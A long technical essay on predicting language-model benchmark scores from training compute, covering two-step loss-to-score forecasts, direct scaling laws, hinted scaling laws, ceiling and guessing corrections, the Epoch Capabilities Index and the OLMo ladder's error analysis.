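But this score was easy to predict. Llama 3 405B got 96.9% on ARC-Challenge after post-training, and an error in task loss that close to the maximum changes the predicted score by only about a sixth as much as it would halfway up the curve. The OLMo 2 models scored a little above 60% on the same benchmark, where the curve is steeper, and the two-step forecasts for them were 10 to 11 points too low. Meta also mentions forecasting several benchmarks but shows the result for only one.

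Meta used a similar procedure to choose its training data. It trained several small models on a candidate mixture, predicted how a large model would do on that mixture, and repeated this for other mixtures. Meta only had to rank the mixtures correctly, so this use can work despite errors that would be serious in a forecast of the score itself.

### Predicting scores directly from compute

In December 2025, Apple researchers proposed leaving out the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* gives the law

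−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. This is close to OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, but it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of the average of the logarithms. A benchmark with some unsolved problems therefore causes no difficulty. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first corrected for guessing:

Q = (score − guessing score) ÷ (1 − guessing score)

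Under the formula, a developer with r times the compute of another has a −ln Q that is r^(−α) times as large. For illustration, suppose α is 0.2 and a developer scores 77.5% on a test with four options per question. A developer with three times the compute would score 81.3%, and one with ten times the compute would score 84.9%.

The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For the simple law, every model had 20 training tokens per parameter. They fitted it to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP, leaving out scores less than five points above guessing, and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They compared four methods:

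| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.5 |
| Direct law with a bend in it | 2.0 |
| Two steps, with a straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 |
| Two steps, with a sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 4.7 |

They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which the second step amplifies. On ARC-Challenge, the two-step sigmoid fit the original runs better than the direct law with a bend, but it extrapolated worse.

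Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. When they predicted accuracy in one step from model size and training tokens, the errors were larger than with two steps on four of eight benchmarks. But they had only 16 finished runs to fit a formula with seven constants, while Apple's researchers had dozens of training budgets to fit a law with two. A direct method probably works best when it has few constants and a lot of data to fit them.

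Apple's result covers only short extrapolations, so it does not show which method would do better over Meta's, which was hundreds of times longer. The researchers also warn that each benchmark has a minimum compute below which the fit is unreliable, and that the exponents may depend on the training recipe. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, scored at the level of guessing in mathematics and programming however much compute they used. The law does not cover post-training.

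A second formula handles over-trained models by replacing compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

On held-out runs that were either larger or more over-trained than those in the fit, its average error was 1.8 points.

### Giving hints to small models

The Marin project's Delphi suite is a more recent, open version of Meta's method. It is a series of models built with one recipe, with budgets from 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, reports that the team registered a forecast of the largest model's loss before training it. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and was within 0.2% of the result. At a loss of 1.9 nats, a 0.2% error would be about 0.004 nats, or about a quarter of the gap that three times as much compute produces in the running example.

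Benchmark scores remained harder to forecast. The Delphi models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP mostly scored near chance, so the team fitted the sigmoid to other developers' models, as Xiao and colleagues had done.

*Hinted Scaling Laws*, from Stanford in 2026, avoids borrowing models by making the benchmark easier. The researchers used three kinds of hint:

- the beginning of a worked solution
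- the whole solution with some of the words hidden
- help from a stronger model that has seen the solution and influences the choice of each token

The hint level H measures how much help a model gets, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. When shown half the words of the solution, every Delphi model with at least 9×10^18 FLOP scored above 7% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Without hints, models below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%.

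The researchers fitted one formula to all the scores, with and without hints:

score = max(F, b + (t − b)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

F is the score of models too weak to benefit, and b and t are the bottom and top of the S-shaped curve. The curve adds the effects of hints and compute, so raising H by β₁/β₂ has the same effect as using ten times the compute. The small models' scores with hints therefore show where the curve rises, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

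With help from the stronger model, Delphi models of at most 10^20 FLOP were enough to forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error by only one point. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects.

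These forecasts needed several training runs for most of the compute budgets. With only the original runs, usually one per budget, the average error of the Delphi forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires reliable worked solutions, which will be harder to get for problems at the limit of what people can solve. Only Delphi was designed as a series with a single recipe, so results for the other families are harder to interpret.

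### From one family to two developers

A successful forecast within one model family shows that the trend for a particular recipe held as compute increased. Meta could have used its fitted line and sigmoid to estimate how much lower its ARC-Challenge score would have been with a third or a tenth of the compute. A rival's model may have a different line, and possibly a different sigmoid.

The line can differ in slope as well as height. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained models that gain layers partway through training. At 10^20 FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as such a model to reach the same loss. The ratio was 1.8 at 1.2×10^21 FLOP, and the fitted laws project 2.7 at 10^25. If the projection holds and only the weaker developer in the running example uses this design,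 a threefold compute advantage almost disappears. A comparison of small models would miss much of this effect.

Chen and colleagues also matched the benchmark results of the 2020 model GPT-3 13B with about a twentieth of its compute. The new design reduces compute by less than a factor of two, so most of the reduction must come from differences in data and training methods.

Xiao and colleagues reversed the two-step method to measure such differences. They used the sigmoid to convert another developer's score back to a loss, then calculated how many parameters a model trained with their own recipe would need to reach that loss. By this measure, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every 3.3 months among the best open models. They note that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Even so, with change this rapid, a curve fitted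 to one developer's models may soon predict another's poorly.

Another approach is to fit one law to many developers' models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this with about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, and report that large variations between model families make a single law difficult to build. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the upper boundary of scores at each level of pretraining compute in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. This boundary gives a reasonable idea of what a developer with good current methods could achieve, so it is more useful for comparing rivals than one company's curve. The boundary was mostly stable over time, but it kept rising in mathematics, where a developer with less compute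 and newer methods could match an older model trained with more.

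## MMLU and GPQA Diamond: why the starting score sets the gap

A compute ratio determines how far apart two developers' models are along a benchmark curve. The gap between their scores in percentage points also depends on where the weaker model is on that curve.

Suppose that on some benchmark every tenfold increase in training compute adds one unit of log-odds. The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and adding one unit to their natural logarithm multiplies them by e, or about 2.72. Three times the compute adds log₁₀ 3 = 0.48 units, which multiplies the odds by 1.61. If scores can run all the way from 0 to 100%, the gaps are:

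| Weaker developer's score | Score with 3× compute | Score with 10× compute | Gap with 3× (points) | Gap with 10× (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 15.2% | 23.2% | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 61.7% | 73.1% | 11.7 | 23.1 |
| 90% | 93.5% | 96.1% | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The differences come from the slope of the logistic curve, which is s(1 − s) at a score of s. A small change in log-odds changes the score by about that change times the slope. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.02 at 2%.

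Six points at the top of the scale may not sound like much, but the same results look different as error rates and odds:

| Weaker developer's score | Errors removed by 3× compute | Errors removed by 10× compute | Odds of a right answer, weaker developer | Odds with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 3% | 1 to 49 | 1 to 18 |
| 50% | 23% | 46% | 1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 35% | 61% | 9 to 1 | 24 to 1 |

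A model that scores 96% makes less than half as many mistakes as one that scores 90%. For someone who has to find and correct every mistake, this difference matters more than the 23-point gap in the middle of the scale, which is a smaller percentage reduction in errors.

### Guessing and faulty questions

On a multiple-choice test, the curve applies to the score after correction for the guessing floor f and the ceiling c:

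(score − f) ÷ (c − f)

When each question has four options, correcting for guessing reduces a raw score of 30% to 7%. On the same curve, tenfold compute would raise the raw score to 37%, and threefold compute would raise it to 33%. Without the correction, the predictions would be 54% and 41%, which are far too high. The correction makes almost no difference for a model at 90%.

Question quality matters more near the top of the score range. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes three kinds of fault: ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, and grading errors, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". A model that answers such questions correctly can still lose marks, so c is below 100%.

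It is hard to say how far below. The 93% ceiling mentioned earlier for MMLU assumes that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) matched 373 MMLU questions to an earlier expert review, and the reviewers had marked only nine of them as flawed, or 2.4%. For a model at 90%, the choice of ceiling changes the predicted gap a great deal:

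| Ceiling | Gap with 3× compute (points) | Gap with 10× compute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 97.6% | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 93% | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Automated checks can help find faulty questions, but they can also flag good ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in models' answers to look for errors in answer keys, and flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. On the flagged questions, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger models agreed on an option the key marks as wrong. The key could be wrong, but a well-designed trick option could produce the same pattern, and the test's makers deliberately wrote such options.

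### Curves fitted to real models

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) is an early example of fitting logistic curves to models from many developers. The curves relate training compute to scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) summarise Owen's result as showing that performance is moderately predictable, and note his point that forecasting is hardest before models reach the steep part of the curve.

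Gundlach and colleagues later used Owen's data on model sizes and training tokens to fit MMLU scores against loss. They inferred each loss from the Chinchilla law because developers had not published comparable ones. The fitted curve levelled off at 80%, but only because no model in the data scored higher. Models have since passed 90%. Setting the ceiling too low makes extra compute look less useful than it is. One unit of log-odds adds only 3 points to an MMLU score of 75% if the ceiling is 80%, but 10 points if the ceiling is 93%.

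Gundlach and colleagues also considered jobs that require several correct answers in a row, which they modelled by raising the score to the power of the number of answers. Longer jobs extended the period in which the developer with more compute had an advantage, because the gap between two models can widen as more correct answers are required. For example, a model that gets 90% of single questions right gets five in a row right 59% of the time, while one at 96% does so 82% of the time, so a 6-point gap becomes 23 points.

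Epoch AI provides better evidence on the slope for difficult tests. It compared scores with estimated training compute on two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. The analysis dates from about the start of 2025, judging by the newest models it mentions. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers kept only questions that two experts had answered correctly and most skilled non-experts had got wrong, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics.

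Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they failed to follow the required format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the increase was about 17 points, with much more scatter. At these rates, tripling compute would add about 6 points on GPQA Diamond and 8 on MATH Level 5.

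The GPQA Diamond figure is close to the hypothetical curve above. After correcting for guessing, a rise from 35% to 47% is almost exactly one unit of log-odds, and a rise from 45% to 57% is about 0.7 units. But scores can rise by a constant number of points per tenfold increase in compute only in the middle of an S-shaped curve, and most of the models Epoch AI tested were still in the lower half.

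Some of the 12 points may also come from better methods, because newer models often have both more compute and better training recipes. Comparing models within one family avoids much of this problem. Llama 3.1 405B had 4.8 times the compute of Llama 3.1 70B and scored 51% against 45%, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. But each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the family's true gain per tenfold increase could easily be 12 points or more, or close to zero.

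The trends also leave out many of the best models of the time, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that scored 70% on GPQA Diamond. Its extra ability came partly from work that pretraining compute does not include.

Scores have since moved to the flat top of the curve. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had called the test clearly saturated in May, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page reports that the company no longer runs it on new models. For a model at 96%, a one-unit increase in log-odds would add about 2.5 points, or five questions. With only 198 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points for each model, so the test could easily fail to show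 a tenfold compute advantage.

These top scores also exceed the estimated ceiling. According to the website labindex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, which would suggest a ceiling near 92%. So either fewer questions are invalid, or models often choose the answer in the key even when the question is invalid.

### Where the S-shape comes from

Fogelson and colleagues derive an S-shaped curve from the loss on each token of an answer.

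1. Assume that the irreducible part of the loss is negligible. A model with a reducible loss of L on a token then gives the correct one a probability p = e^(−L).
2. Suppose the answer is T tokens long and every token must be right. If the tokens are independent, the probability of a correct answer is p multiplied by itself T times:

   accuracy ≈ e^(−L·T)

3. Substituting the power law for reducible loss, L = A·C^(−γ), gives

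   accuracy ≈ exp(−A·T·C^(−γ))

In this derivation, accuracy follows a Gompertz curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve is steepest at a score of 37%, whereas a logistic curve is steepest at 50%. The equation can be written as −ln(accuracy) = A·T·C^(−γ), which has the same form as the law Apple's researchers fitted directly to benchmark scores. The derivation is therefore one explanation for why their simple formula worked.

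It also shows why the starting score matters. With the reducible losses from the running example and the corrected Chinchilla constants, answers of different lengths give these scores:

| Length of answer (tokens) | 10^25 FLOP | 3×10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Gap with 10× compute (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 92.5% | 93.9% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 38.9% | 46.0% | 53.4% | 14.5 |
| 40 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 8.1% | 5.9 |

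The loss gap is 0.032 nats per token in every row. Only the answer length differs, and it determines where the two models are on the curve. The rows are illustrations, because the loss on a benchmark's answers can differ greatly from the loss on general text.

The independence assumption fails in several ways. Once a model has started on the right approach to a problem, many of the following tokens are easy, while one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. A model may also correct an earlier mistake. The outcome therefore depends more on a few decisive tokens than on the total length. The formula also assumes that there is one correct wording and that the model samples each token according to its probabilities. If the model always picks the most likely token instead, it chooses a correct token with probability 0.6 just as reliably as one with probability 0.99.

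Questions also differ in difficulty, which flattens the curve. If half of a benchmark's answers were one token long and half were 40 tokens long, the table implies that the weaker developer would score 47% and the one with ten times the compute would score 51%, a gap of only 4 points. On a benchmark of equally difficult questions, a weaker developer at 47% would trail by about 14 points. Fogelson and colleagues give a similar warning about repeated attempts at the same questions, where the shape of the curve depends partly on the mix of difficulties, which benchmark designers rarely choose deliberately.

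### Scores that converge while error rates keep falling

When L·T is small, e^(−L·T) is close to 1 − L·T, so the error rate is roughly L·T. Halving the error rate then requires halving the loss, which takes about 50 times the compute under the corrected Chinchilla constants. On the logistic curve from the worked example, halving a small error rate takes only about five times the compute. Two S-shaped curves can therefore look similar in the middle but imply very different compute requirements for the last few points.

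If the error rate is ε, ln(1/ε) rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. It grows by the same amount each time the score gains another nine, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and has no upper limit, while the score can't go above 100%. The earlier result from Fogelson and colleagues, that the loss gap eventually shrinks to zero even if the compute ratio keeps growing, holds for any bounded measure that never falls as compute rises. It therefore applies to the gap in scores, but the gap in ln(1/ε) keeps growing.

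For example, on the logistic curve with a constant tenfold compute ratio, the stronger model's score rises from 96.1% to 99.6% as the weaker model's rises from 90% to 99%. The gap shrinks from 6.1 points to 0.6, but the weaker model still makes more than 2.5 times as many mistakes.

Fogelson and colleagues use two software engineers to show when each measure is appropriate. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time. For this engineer, the difference between two very reliable agents eventually stops mattering. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable risk of failure. If a task has n independent steps, the longest one that a model completes with probability q has

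n = ln q ÷ ln(1 − ε)

steps. At a 50% chance of success, a model with an error rate of 10% per step can manage between six and seven steps, and one with an error rate of 3.9% can manage 17. For the second engineer, the stronger developer's lead can keep growing for as long as its error rate keeps falling faster.

The gap between two developers can close even on a measure with no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues show that this happens if the measure grows smoothly enough and more slowly than ln(ln C).

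### Separating ability from difficulty

A single score can't tell a weak model from a hard test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) separates the two by using many models' scores on many benchmarks at once. The method, which Ho and colleagues set out, assumes that

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ is the logistic function. Each model has one ability, while each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions vary: a benchmark with questions of similar difficulty has a steep curve, and one with a wide mix has a shallow curve.

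The fit is possible because some models have been tested on more than one benchmark. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second must be harder. This puts a model tested only on the second benchmark on the same scale as one tested only on the first. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute.

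The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that those two models have no uncertainty on the scale, and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

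According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current version of the index also rescales scores so that guessing counts as zero and the highest attainable score counts as one. This correction can be large for benchmarks with faulty questions. An early version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its main questions. The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and a model needs at least four scores to get a rating.

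An ECI gap measures a difference in ability. The same gap can mean a different number of points on each benchmark, because each has its own curve relating ability to score. Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But even a large ECI gap can produce almost no difference in score on a benchmark where both models are near 0% or both are near 100%.

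To find out what compute is worth on this scale, Ho and colleagues fitted

ability = k × ln C + b

within three families of Llama models. Here k is the gain from compute and b reflects the quality of the training recipe. The values of k were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. At the average, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of ability and three times adds 0.18. Their estimates for the two anchor models differ by 0.7 to 0.8 units, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tenfold compute is thus worth roughly 9 to 11 ECI points, and threefold compute 4 to 5.

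Time horizons make these numbers easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Ho and colleagues found that ability closely tracks the logarithm of time horizon. Under their formula, ten times the compute would make the horizon about four times as long, and three times the compute would double it. Between the lowest and highest values of k, the multiplier for ten times the compute ranges from about 3 to 5.5. In data up to late 2025, leading models gained 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold compute advantage equalled about eight months of progress and a threefold advantage about four.

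One weakness of the index is that it compresses many skills into one number, even though developers specialise in different ones. Several Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Newer benchmarks may also look harder than they are, because few models have yet scored well on them.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that general capability has no natural unit either. It compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The objection is right about the ECI's intervals, which depend on the assumption of a logistic curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The ECI can still rank models and predict their scores, even though equal intervals on it may not represent equal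 increases in capability.

### How far scores vary at equal compute

The slope k describes developers who keep the same recipe, as the two in the running example do. Scores from real developers vary widely even when their training compute is similar. These are some of the GPQA Diamond results that Epoch AI collected:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.3×10^24 | 29% |
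| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1.3×10^24 | 43% |
| Mistral Large | 1.1×10^25 | 34% |
| GLM-4 | 1.2×10^25 | 36% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8×10^25 | 42% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1×10^25 | 33% |

The first two models used the same compute but scored 14 points apart, a larger gap than the average gain from a tenfold increase in compute. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also beat GPT-4 by 10 points with about a sixteenth of the compute. Several of these compute figures are rough guesses, and the one for GLM-4 could be wrong by a factor of ten, but those for the first two models are based on published model sizes and token counts.

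Ruan and colleagues found that the slope also varies between model families. Within each family, a measure of general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the gain per tenfold increase in compute was 0.13 for OPT and 0.52 for Llama 2. Part of this fourfold difference may again come from the starting score, because they built the measure from raw benchmark scores and the weaker families were nearer the flat bottom of the curves.

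Zhang and colleagues estimated an upper boundary that allows for this variation. The boundary is the 98th percentile of post-trained models' scores at each level of compute. They chose this over the highest score because a few models in every family are outliers. They fitted an S-shaped curve and penalised predictions that were too low much more heavily than those that were too high, which pushed the curve up until about 98% of models fell below it.

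At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary was 83% on an instruction-following test, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. When Zhang and colleagues used boundaries from one period to predict the next, including compute reduced their prediction penalty by only about a fifth compared with using a single fixed ceiling for each benchmark. Compute helps predict what a developer can reach, but it leaves much unexplained over this range of models.

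Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but well below it in mathematics and instruction following. A developer with less compute can therefore catch up more through post-training in those two areas.

The effect of model size shows the same contrast. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger models kept their advantage. A small developer that had caught up in mathematics could therefore still be far behind in general knowledge.

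## The OLMo model ladder: how prediction errors add up

Both steps of the calculation can introduce errors, and an error in the predicted loss also affects the predicted score, because the benchmark curve uses that loss as its input. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, measured the two errors separately when it forecast the scores of its OLMo 2 models. Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of small models to make these forecasts.

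### The ladder and its targets

The ladder has sixteen models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The first target was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the second was a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the ladder as a share of it |
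|---|---|---|
| All sixteen ladder models | 5.2×10^21 | |
| 7B target | 1.6×10^23 | 3.2% |
| 13B target | 3.9×10^23 | 1.3% |

The largest ladder run used about 2×10^21 FLOP, and the forecasts were for models trained with roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute. The small models had the same architecture and data mixture as the targets, which makes this an easier case than predicting a rival's model.

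Step one applies the Chinchilla formula to task loss, and step two uses a sigmoid. For MMLU the fitted formulas were

task loss = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

score = 1 − 0.74 ÷ (1 + e^(−4.83·(task loss − 0.62)))

with task loss in bits per byte. The curve runs from 26%, close to guessing, up to 100%.

Step one fitted five constants to only sixteen data points. Step two had about 1,400 data points because it also used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The answer text with the lowest loss counted as the model's choice, so the model never had to name an option by its letter. Even small models beat guessing on many tasks in this format.

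### The error in each step

To test the second step alone, Bhagia and colleagues put the finished target's actual task loss into the curve, so any remaining error comes from the curve. The first three columns of figures below are relative errors for the 7B target, and the last two give the error of the whole chain in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Loss (step one) | Score from true loss (step two) | Score from both steps | 7B, points | 13B, points |
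|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

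On the first four benchmarks, the chain was accurate to about 2 points. Over all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. The average error in the first step, predicting loss, rose from 5.2% for the 7B model to 6.6% for the 13B model, the more distant target. The average error of the curve stayed about the same (3.7% and 3.5%).

On ARC-Challenge, the two errors added up. The 7B model scored about 61.5%. Even given the true loss, the curve predicted a score about 4.7 points too low. The predicted loss was also too high, which lowered the prediction by another 5.7 points. On Social IQa, the predicted loss was again too high, but the final error was smaller than the curve's own error, so the two errors must have partly cancelled.

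A final forecast can therefore be close even when both steps behind it are wrong. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, out of their main results because its measurements were noisy. Its predicted loss was 11.4% off and its curve 4.3% off, yet the chained forecast missed by only 1.8%. Someone who saw only the 1.8% might trust the method for the next model, where the errors may not cancel.

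The largest loss errors are connected with the floor, the lowest loss the formula allows. For ARC-Easy the fitted floor was 0.56 bits per byte, but the reported error implies that the 13B model reached about 0.51. For CommonsenseQA the fitted floor was zero, and the predicted loss was too low. Sixteen small runs did not determine either floor well, which is also a weakness of the Chinchilla law.

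Larger ladders generally produced more accurate predictions. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder to 0.1% of the 7B target's compute, the MMLU error was around 12%, compared with 1.3% for the full ladder. Adding larger models reduced the error more reliably than training small ones for longer. Forecasts from the same sixteen models for OLMo 2 32B, which used more than 200 times the whole ladder's compute, were worse overall but still within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

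### Noise as a warning

Before training a target model, Bhagia and colleagues wanted to know which forecasts to distrust. They calculated how much the task loss and score varied across the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. A model changes little over that stretch, so large swings suggest a noisy benchmark.

The four benchmarks with the steadiest losses were HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and MMLU, the same four that had the best forecasts. Across ten benchmarks, including the two noisy ones left out of the table, the variation in loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of step two. However, much of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which had the noisiest loss and a 23.7% error. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33. The check seems good at finding benchmarks that are safe to forecast but poor at ranking the others. For example, ARC-Challenge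 had the worst forecast, although its loss varied less than average.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 30 tasks, using the last 30 checkpoints of the 13B target itself, and found a correlation of 0.65 between noise and forecast error. The team also trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, changing only the initial random parameters in ten and only the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more between these models also tended to vary more between the checkpoints of a single run. A developer can therefore roughly estimate run-to-run noise from the checkpoints of one run.

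Averaging several checkpoints of each small model reduced the forecast error on 20 of the 30 tasks, including GSM8K, where it fell from 7.5% to 3.9%. Forecasting the loss on correct answers instead of scores helped more, cutting the error for the 30-task average from 2.3% to 0.4%, although it made the forecasts for some tasks much worse. A forecast of loss still has to go through the second step to produce a score, so this does not solve the original problem.

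### A rule for combining the errors

For small errors, the curve is nearly straight around the predicted loss, so

score error ≈ slope × loss error + curve error

The slope is the change in score per unit of loss, and the curve error is the error that remains when the loss is exactly right. The rule works on ARC-Challenge. The loss forecast was too high by about 0.05 bits per byte, and the score on that part of the curve falls by about 1.1 points for every 0.01 increase in loss. The score forecast should therefore be 5 to 6 points too low, which agrees with the 5.7 above.

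Squaring both sides and averaging over many hypothetical repetitions gives the variance:

Var(score) ≈ slope² × Var(loss) + Var(curve) + 2 × slope × Cov(loss, curve)

Equally large loss errors can cause very different errors in predicted benchmark scores, because the slope of the fitted curve differs between benchmarks. At its steepest, the HellaSwag curve changes by 2.3 points for every 0.01 bits per byte, and the CommonsenseQA curve by only 0.5. The CommonsenseQA prediction could therefore be close even with a poor loss forecast, but a close HellaSwag prediction required a very accurate one, which the ladder produced.

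The last term, the covariance, is zero if the two steps use independent data. In the ladder, both steps used the same sixteen runs, so if the largest of those models had happened to train badly, both fits would have changed. Suppose the loss contributes a standard deviation of 4 points to the error in the score and the curve contributes 3. The total standard deviation is 5.0 points if the errors are independent, 6.1 if their effects on the score have a correlation of 0.5, and 3.6 if the correlation is −0.5.

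Bootstrapping the whole chain accounts for the covariance without estimating it separately. Each repetition refits both steps to the same random resample of the sixteen runs, so sampling error carries through both. The middle 95% of the predicted scores form an interval, which can be asymmetric, as it should be near the top or bottom of an S-shaped curve.

Combining two separate intervals loses this information. Taking the worst end of both usually gives a range that is too wide, and adding their variances assumes the errors are independent.

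The researcher should resample whole runs, because neighbouring checkpoints of one model are too similar to count as independent evidence. Treating the 1,400 checkpoints as separate experiments would greatly understate the uncertainty in the curve.

Neither the formula nor the bootstrap detects a wrong functional form. Refitting a sigmoid a thousand times does not help if the benchmark follows some other curve, or no stable curve. Testing the chain on larger models left out of the fit is a better check. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) did this for the loss step, using the Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the losses of larger models. A power law was off by 1.34% on average, and a surface that is quadratic in the logarithms of its inputs was off by 0.79%. At a loss of 1.9 nats, those errors are 0.025 and 0.015 nats, so the choice of functional form matters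 at the scale of the gaps in the running example.

### What cancels in a gap

Two forecasts from the same fit share many of their errors. The 13B OLMo model had about 2.4 times the compute of the 7B model, so the pair is a small version of the running example. On ARC-Challenge, the forecasts for the two models were too low by 10.4 and 11.1 points, but the predicted gap between the models was wrong by only 0.7 points.

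Even when the errors in two forecasts mostly cancel, the remaining error can be large relative to the gap. On ARC-Easy, the forecasts were too low by 8.0 and 10.0 points, which made the predicted gap 2.0 points too small. The real gap was only about 2.6 points, so the forecast missed most of it. The fitted loss floor was too high, and the fitted loss was already so close to it that extra compute was predicted to help very little.

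In the running example, suppose that lowering the loss by 0.032 nats raises the score by one unit of log-odds, and that the weaker developer scores 50%. The stronger one, with ten times the compute, scores 73%, a gap of 23 points. If both losses turn out 0.03 nats higher than predicted, which is about the standard error of the Chinchilla floor, the scores become 28% and 51%. Each forecast was wrong by 22 points, but the gap is still about 23. If both losses are instead 0.03 nats lower than predicted, the scores are 72% and 87%, and the gap shrinks to between 15 and 16 points because the curve relating loss to score flattens at high scores. A shared loss error cancels completely only where the curve is equally steep for both models. Once the weaker model exists, measuring its score removes most of this problem.

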